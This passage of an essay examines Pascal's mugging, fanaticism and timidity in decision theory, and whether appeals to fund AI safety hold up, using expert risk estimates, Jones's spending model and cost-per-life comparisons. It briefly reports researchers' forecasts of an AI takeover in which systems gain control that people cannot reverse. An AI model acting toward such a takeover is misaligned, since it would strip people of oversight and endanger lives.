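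There are three ways to respond. You can refuse one of the trades because, at some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. You can accept every trade, which commits you to giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of something vastly better. They call this recklessness, though most philosophers now know it, or something very close to it, as fanaticism. Or you can agree that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first, which means giving up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas didn't pursue this last option, though they thought their results might reasonably make it more attractive.

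Timidity is hard to turn into a plausible rule, even though it sounds like common sense. One version ignores every outcome whose probability is below a threshold. Besides the trouble with centuries and minutes, this version can leave a person with no outcomes to consider. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, and someone who ignores them all will see no value in the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas repaired the rule by arranging the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at either end, except to break ties. But suppose a project would create 10<sup>80</sup> good lives, with a probability a trillionth of a percent below the threshold. Under the repaired rule, it is no better than a project that would create a single good life with a probability just above the threshold. The rule also still allows long shots to dominate.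 If the threshold is 0.00001, a big enough prize with a probability of 0.000011 outweighs any certain good.

The other common version puts an upper limit on value, like the bounded utility functions that de Blanc had recommended for his agents. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit, and you must choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. You would have to choose the first, because the extra happy years would add less value than the extra second of misery would take away. The limit therefore distorts an ordinary choice that involves no small probabilities.

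A limit also makes today's choices depend on distant galaxies. If enough happy people already live there, the universe's value is near the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people on Earth out of poverty would hardly increase it. Beckstead and Thomas found this absurd. A limit can also lead people to act on improbable stories, even if they adopted it to avoid doing so. Beckstead and Thomas imagined a utopia with a small doubt about whether its happy history is genuine. Its citizens would do better to help a few people in the unlikely case that the history is a fraud than to help everybody in the likely case that it isn't, because there is much room for improvement only if the history is a fraud.

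Timid people must also give up trades that look even better than the devil's. One example starts with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change makes the winning ticket save 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time, which is surely an improvement. The second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives, and the winning ticket saves nobody the other 1% of the time. Each change multiplies the likely benefit by ten and saves one fewer life in an unlikely case, but someone who is timid about lives saved may have to reject one of the changes.

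Fanatics also face problems. One involves the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with infinite expected value. If the prizes are in units of value, a fanatic prefers a ticket for the game to any prize it can pay. A fanatic with tickets for two separate games would therefore swap whatever prize the first game paid for the second ticket, even though the two tickets were equally good before either game began.

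A fanatic must also pursue infinite value. If a tiny chance of a vast finite good beats any certainty, the same chance of an infinite good must beat it too, which brings back Pascal's original wager. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants of ours who must divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value, which they are nearly sure is impossible. Fanatics would spend almost everything on the search and never stop, even as they became more certain that it was hopeless.

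Finally, a person may be unsure whether fanaticism is true. Some philosophers treat moral doubt like any other uncertainty, and give each theory a weight in an overall expected value. One fanatical theory is then enough to make the whole sum unbounded, however little weight it gets, and the person has to act like a fanatic. This is rather like Pascal's mugging, with a theory in place of the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas thought it might be a reason to handle moral doubt some other way.

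Their argument takes an easy reply away from each side of the donation dispute. A critic cannot refute an appeal just by showing that it leads to something like the devil's last ticket, because every alternative has results about as strange. Nor can a supporter dismiss the strangeness by saying that rational people use expected value. But most of this concerns cases in which the chance of success is minute. A donor who thinks AI safety research has a 5% chance of preventing disaster can be as timid as Yudkowsky and still fund it. Petra Kosonen went further. According to a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she argues that people can discount small probabilities and still put the far future first.

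### The mugger in the pub

The muggers in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's stories relied on claims of magic, and could always promise more of it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a 2021 dialogue by Dylan Balfour, a philosopher at Edinburgh, features a mugger who does neither. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Blaise Pascal to buy him a pint, and says that humanity will die out if the descendant refuses.

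The stranger gives Pascal some reading, including Bostrom's 2013 paper, and Pascal agrees that ten quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) people could live on Earth in the next billion years. The stranger then says that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery that makes the beer also makes vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion and, if it is real, the chance that his £2 will make the difference at one in a million. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion (10<sup>−15</sup>). Multiplying it by 10<sup>16</sup> lives gives an expected ten lives saved for a £2 pint.

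Pascal then objects that humanity would probably die of something else before the billion years were up. He puts the chance of that at 99%, which cuts the pint's value to 0.1 lives. Bostrom left this out of his cautious calculation, and the same correction would reduce his 100 million lives to one million. The mugger replies that an average life has some 20,000 days, so the pint is still worth 200 of them, and Pascal pays. The correct figure is 2,000 days, a tenth of 20,000.

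This mugger cannot add another zero whenever Pascal hesitates, since the number of future people comes from the astronomy and demography in the papers. That makes him more like a real fundraiser and also easier to refuse. At $1,600 per life, £2 spent on mosquito nets saves about 0.0017 lives. If the pint has a one in a million chance of saving the vaccine, it looks about 60 times better. If the chance is one in 100 million, the pint saves 0.001 lives, fewer than the nets. Pascal guessed the one in a million figure and had no way to tell in the pub whether it was a hundred times too high. He can refuse the stranger because he doubts the estimate, without giving up expected value.

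Balfour's second trap is harder to escape. The mugger warns Pascal that the future of humanity will now mug him every waking moment. Suppose Pascal has to choose between two shops, and the road to one passes a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The mugger says he should drive to the other. Pascal replies that the shop near the diplomats has calming blue packaging, while the other has a fierce orange. His custom might help keep the blue shop open, and some future leader who shops there might be a little less likely to start a war. He hopes that all such possibilities balance out. The mugger says they would have to balance exactly, which they almost certainly don't, and even the smallest difference decides what Pascal must do.

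Szabo warned in 2012 that any number of threats fit the same reasoning. Balfour shows that nobody has to make these threats, because a person can invent one for every act. Yudkowsky gave the mugger's reply about exact balance in 2007 with an AI in mind, but it applies equally to a human donor. If Pascal takes that reply seriously, he cannot buy groceries. If he doesn't, he needs a reason to treat a charity's story differently from the one about the envoy, and the only good reason would be better evidence for the charity's story.

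### What a fanatic should fund

Even someone who accepts fanaticism has to estimate probabilities, and people make mistakes about small ones. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell continued Bostrom's dialogue, adding a friend who tries to help Pascal prepare for the next mugger. Suppose half of all muggers have one chance in 10<sup>16</sup> of being honest, half have one in 10<sup>20</sup>, and Pascal can't tell them apart. The average chance of honesty is about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. If he judges that a mugger belongs to the more honest half and accepts an offer with an apparent expected return of 1.5 times his money, the true expected return is only 0.75 times his money.

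Errors in estimating very small chances also tend to push the average estimate up. People misjudge such chances by factors, so a person may be as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. If the true chance is 10<sup>−15</sup>, guesses of 10<sup>−14</sup>, 10<sup>−15</sup> and 10<sup>−16</sup> average 3.7 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, nearly four times the true value. Russell's characters apply this to imaginary donors of the 21st century, who must choose between nets that ward off fevers and a project to build "magical machines". They conclude that such donors should plan in advance to mark down their estimates for the machines.

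Russell didn't think this solved the problem. The markdown is always finite, so a large enough promise overcomes it. It can even turn into a markup. In the first example, suppose Pascal judges that the mugger belongs to the less honest half, and at those odds the offer is worth 1.5 times what he pays. The true average is so much higher than Pascal's guess that the offer is actually worth 7,500 times what he pays, so he should plan to trust the mugger who seems less honest. The practical advice is still sound for a donor who has only a rough estimate and can't check it, and it is close to what Karnofsky had recommended in 2011.

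Fanaticism, then, would not vindicate an appeal for AI safety in particular. On this view, some tiny chance of a large enough good beats any sure thing, whoever offers it, so an appeal that wins by the size of its promise can lose to one that promises more. Suppose one group asks for money to protect 10<sup>52</sup> future lives. Another says it might make 10<sup>80</sup> lives possible, and a donor thinks its chance of success is 10<sup>20</sup> times smaller. The second group's payoff is 10<sup>28</sup> times larger, so a fanatic would judge its offer 100 million times better. A third group could beat both by promising eternal life.

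Many of the rivals are respectable causes. Alexander pointed out that the argument for AI safety applies equally to asteroids. It also applies to pandemics, nuclear war and even mosquito nets because, as Karnofsky had told Kaas, healthier and richer countries might be slightly better at keeping humanity alive. If $1,000 lowers the risk of extinction by 10<sup>−12</sup> when spent on AI safety and by 10<sup>−15</sup> when spent on nets, AI safety does 1,000 times as much for the far future, whether that holds 10<sup>16</sup> people or 10<sup>52</sup>. If the figure for AI safety is instead 10<sup>−16</sup>, nets do ten times as much. A fanatic choosing between them needs to know how much $1,000 changes the risk in each case, and knowing the number of future people doesn't help with that.

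## 2023–2026: Appeals that cite high probabilities, and what remains of the charge

Between 2023 and 2026, many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at several percent or more. These probabilities were not minute, so people who appealed for action on AI no longer needed to mention a future in which people settle other galaxies. But these were estimates of the danger, and a donor also had to know how much a gift would reduce it.

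### Estimates of the danger

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some of them gave very high answers. When another question asked respondents to assume that AI would outperform people at every task, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. MIRI's governance team cited this result in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

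Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take part in the survey. He declined, and told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replied that three of the survey's four wordings produced a median of 5% and the fourth produced 10%. This shows that the wording made little difference, but not whether worried researchers were more willing to respond. Self-selection can matter a great deal. People who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question.

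Individual researchers gave higher figures in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic that September, warning that AI could kill everybody. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", Semafor reported. Amodei, who had worked out the formula for Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment in 2011 and was now Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

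Christiano, who had argued with Steinhardt about the eight lives per dollar in 2011, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Two months later Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him how likely an AI takeover was. He said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. EconoTimes (2026) reported his longer-term estimate in *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported from a lecture in Toronto that by a takeover Christiano meant that AI systems would be in charge and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a weaker claim than saying that humanity would go extinct.

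The table adds two high estimates collected by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, and two low ones from Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

| Who | Outcome | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given | 5% |
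| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills everyone | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover, if AI companies take no proactive steps | 3 years | Near 50% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 3 years | 70% |
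| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 | About 3% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Doom from AI | None given | Under 0.01% |

Some of these figures conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different outcomes, periods and conditions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, uses another outcome, the death of more than 10% of the world's population. But LeCun's and Hubinger's estimates are too far apart for differences in wording to explain.

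The high estimates concern systems that nobody has built yet. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. He was worried about future systems, which might become able to improve themselves. A person can therefore think present models are fairly safe and still give a 10% chance of disaster within ten years, but the safety of present models is weak evidence for or against that estimate.

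### Whether such numbers have a basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, criticized the estimates in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They considered three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar events in the past, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a well-tested theory, which nobody has for advanced AI. The third is to rely on a forecaster's own judgment, and they did not think governments should base policy on that.

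This objection has largely replaced the Pascal's mugging charge. Karnofsky made a similar one in 2010, but about a probability that he knew only to be very low. Narayanan and Kapoor's version applies equally to a claimed probability of 10% or 50%, so raising the estimate does not answer it.

They also argued that a forecaster's record on other questions is little help, because skill at predicting rare events is hard to measure. Forecasting contests often score an answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose somebody gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million. If it doesn't happen, the penalty is only 0.0001. A hundred such answers add up to the same penalty as a single 10% forecast for something that doesn't happen. A forecaster can therefore overestimate remote dangers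 by a factor of 10,000 and still have a good record.

Axios explained that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". If researchers use the number that way, twenty of them saying 10% is hardly more evidence than one saying it. Kruel objected in 2012 to guesses of 50% made on such grounds, and his objection would also apply to a guess of 10%.

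Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, which is a reason to give less weight to some of the low estimates of the risk. But people who have studied the danger may have done so because they already feared it, as was probably true of the Harvard audience, so their high estimates should also get somewhat less weight.

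None of this shows that 10% is too high. LeCun's figure of under 0.01% is a much more confident claim with no better basis in past cases or tested theory. A government that sets all these estimates aside and leaves AI companies alone is still acting as if the danger were small. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to reject a policy that makes sense at 10% but not at 2%. Their argument is weaker against measures that would be worthwhile at either figure.

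### What fundraisers now write

MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025. Its appeal, MIRI (2025), says that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. It calls this the default outcome, adds that people can still prevent it, and asks for $6 million. It gives no probability, and it doesn't estimate how many lives a dollar would save or how many people might live in the future. MIRI's treaty proposal, written for governments, does quote other people's probabilities.

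MIRI's work had also changed. Until about 2022 it mainly did technical research, the successor to the Friendly AI work that Salamon and Karnofsky had argued about. By 2025 it was trying to persuade the world to stop building superhuman AI. It reported that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller, that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, and that its chief executive had testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee. These are intermediate results, which critics had asked the institute for in 2010. They show that people are paying attention, though MIRI acknowledged that it did not yet know how much action would follow.

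Other groups also based their appeals on their plans. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* described its research topics for 2026, such as how to improve the character of AI systems, and noted that Coefficient Giving and Longview, another adviser to donors, had endorsed the group. The Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 to expand and to keep twelve months of reserves. A donor can check whether a group carries out its plans or has the reserves it says it has, but it is much harder to check whether the plans lower the risk. An endorsement helps with this only if the endorser can tell.

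The old charge does not fit MIRI's appeal, which does not multiply a probability by a payoff. But the appeal also gives donors no way to estimate even roughly what their money achieves, and the fundraiser's results show how hard that is. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, matched the first $1.6 million. Early donors had reason to think their gifts were being doubled, since MIRI had received only about $515,000 by Christmas. But the final total exceeded the matching limit by about $200,000, so MIRI would still have received the full match if any one donor of a smaller amount had given nothing.

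In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraising goal. Shortly afterward Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. These gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. However dangerous AI is, the next small gift would presumably do less than one made in early December, and a $1,000 gift made in December may only have saved the anonymous donor $1,000 if that donor chose the amount to fill the gap.

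### Defenses from ordinary risks

People often act on chances of 1% or 10%, as when they buy insurance or agree to surgery, and nobody calls this Pascal's mugging. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, an essay mostly about the suffering of insects, makes this point against readers who dismiss any argument that contains a large number. Russian roulette would still be unacceptable if the gun had more than ten chambers. The essay advises people to think again if they dismiss a risk above about one in 10,000 as Pascal's mugging. It also observes that people rarely call a worry Pascalian unless it would require them to change their own lives, and that nobody says this about the fear that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear.

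These examples refute someone who ignores a 10% danger because it probably won't happen. They don't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because the odds in Russian roulette can be worked out by counting the revolver's chambers.

The essay defends acting on a small individual chance of making the difference on AI, much as Beckstead and Lewis defended voting. Both arguments assume that everyone working together would have a serious effect, which the critics of AI safety charities doubt in the case of AI.

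Axios compared the danger to boarding a plane, which almost nobody would do if the manufacturer's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Christiano also spoke about his listeners' own lives, telling the audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Neither appeal needs astronomical stakes, and both are good arguments that a 10% risk is unacceptable.

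But a passenger who refuses to board avoids the danger entirely, while a donor who gives $1,000 to AI safety still faces it along with everyone else. Christiano's request was closer to grounding the plane. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security was good enough to prevent theft, which he thought might take six to twelve months. The companies could do this themselves, but a donor can only pay someone to try to persuade them.

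High estimates of the danger also weaken appeals that rely on the far future. If extinction had a 10% chance in every decade, humanity would have about one chance in 38,000 of lasting another thousand years, and effectively no chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years on Earth. Supporters can reply that the danger will pass once people know how to build AI safely. That may be true, but the value of preventing extinction this decade then depends on another uncertain estimate, the chance that later decades are much safer. An appeal that counts only people now alive doesn't need that estimate.

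### Jones's model

In a March 2025 draft, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much a country should spend on reducing the risk if it cares only about people now alive. He started from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He also pointed out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

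In his model, people spend part of their income on safety every year until a fixed date, when the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If they spend *x*, the risk is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*<sub>0</sub> + *φδ*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*αx*</sup>.

Here *δ*<sub>0</sub> is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *α* measures how quickly money removes it. For his main case Jones assumed a 1% risk, half of it removable, and a wait of ten years. He also assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. In the model, optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

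Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Jones gave no weight to future generations in any of these figures. Adding one future generation, as large as the present population, raised the best level of spending in the main case from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

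But 15.8% of GDP looks too high for a 1% risk. By Jones's own values, eliminating all of the half of the risk that spending can remove is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that half, a benefit worth about 40% of one year's GDP. The model appears to count ten years of spending when it calculates the benefit but only one year when it calculates the cost.

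If the model counts the cost of all ten years, the first dollar spent on a 1% risk returns about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. Counting one future generation the way Jones does would triple the return to a little over a dollar, so the case for spending at a 1% risk would depend on people not yet born. At a 10% risk, the corrected model again gives 15.8% even with no weight on future generations. Jones's conclusion therefore fits the risk that Hubinger described better than the one Jones assumed. The abstract of the published chapter says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios, and does not mention this problem.

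Even without the correction, the result depends heavily on how effective the spending is. Jones showed that if it is a fifth as effective as in his main case, the best amount to spend is zero. He assumed the level of effectiveness rather than estimating it from any real project.

Some supporters treated the model as an argument for more funding. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post, converted the results to between 1% and 8% of American GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of a thousand. The post's upper figures are inconsistent, because if 1% of GDP is $290 billion, 8% is about $2.3 trillion. Even if a society spends far too little on a problem, a particular charity may have no good use for more money, as the Singularity Institute's staff had said of themselves in 2011.

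### An illustration with a 10% risk

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and $1 billion of safety work would reduce this to 9.9%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the work would save 0.001 × 8.2 billion, or 8.2 million, lives in expectation, at about $120 per life. A donor who gives $1,000 would lower the risk by only one in a billion, even though the risk itself is 10%.

The table shows what happens if the money works a thousand times better or worse. (A thousand times better cannot mean that $1 billion removes ten times the whole risk, so the table changes the price of the same reduction.)

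| Cost of lowering the risk from 10% to 9.9% | Cost per life saved | Lives saved per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 12 cents | 8,200 |
| $1 billion | $122 | 8.2 |
| $1 trillion | $122,000 | 0.0082 |

The number of people at risk is the same in all three cases. At $1 million, the work saves about eight lives per dollar, the same as Salamon's 2009 estimate. In the middle case, AI safety does about 41 times as much good per dollar as mosquito nets, if nets save a life for $5,000. At $1 trillion, nets do about 24 times as much good per dollar as AI safety, so AI safety is a poor choice for a donor who cares about present lives.

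The size of the danger matters less, at least among people who think it is serious. In the middle case, the cost per life is $244 at a 5% risk and $24 at a 50% risk. At 0.01%, the top of LeCun's range, it is $122,000 even if $1 billion works as well as the middle case assumes, so LeCun is the only person in the earlier table who doesn't need to argue about effectiveness.

The $1 trillion case is not absurdly pessimistic, since lowering the risk by 1% of its current level costs roughly $840 billion under Jones's main assumptions. A government could reasonably pay $1 trillion. Counting only the 340 million or so people in the United States, each life saved would cost about $2.9 million, well below the $10 million that American agencies use to value a life. But the same work can still be a bad buy for a donor deciding between an AI safety charity and mosquito nets.

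Adding Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives would lower the cost to ten cents per life even in the $1 trillion case, as long as the work reduces the risk. If the work instead speeds up the building of dangerous AI and raises the risk from 10% to 10.1%, the expected loss is 8.2 million present lives. Counting future lives makes that loss more than a million times larger.
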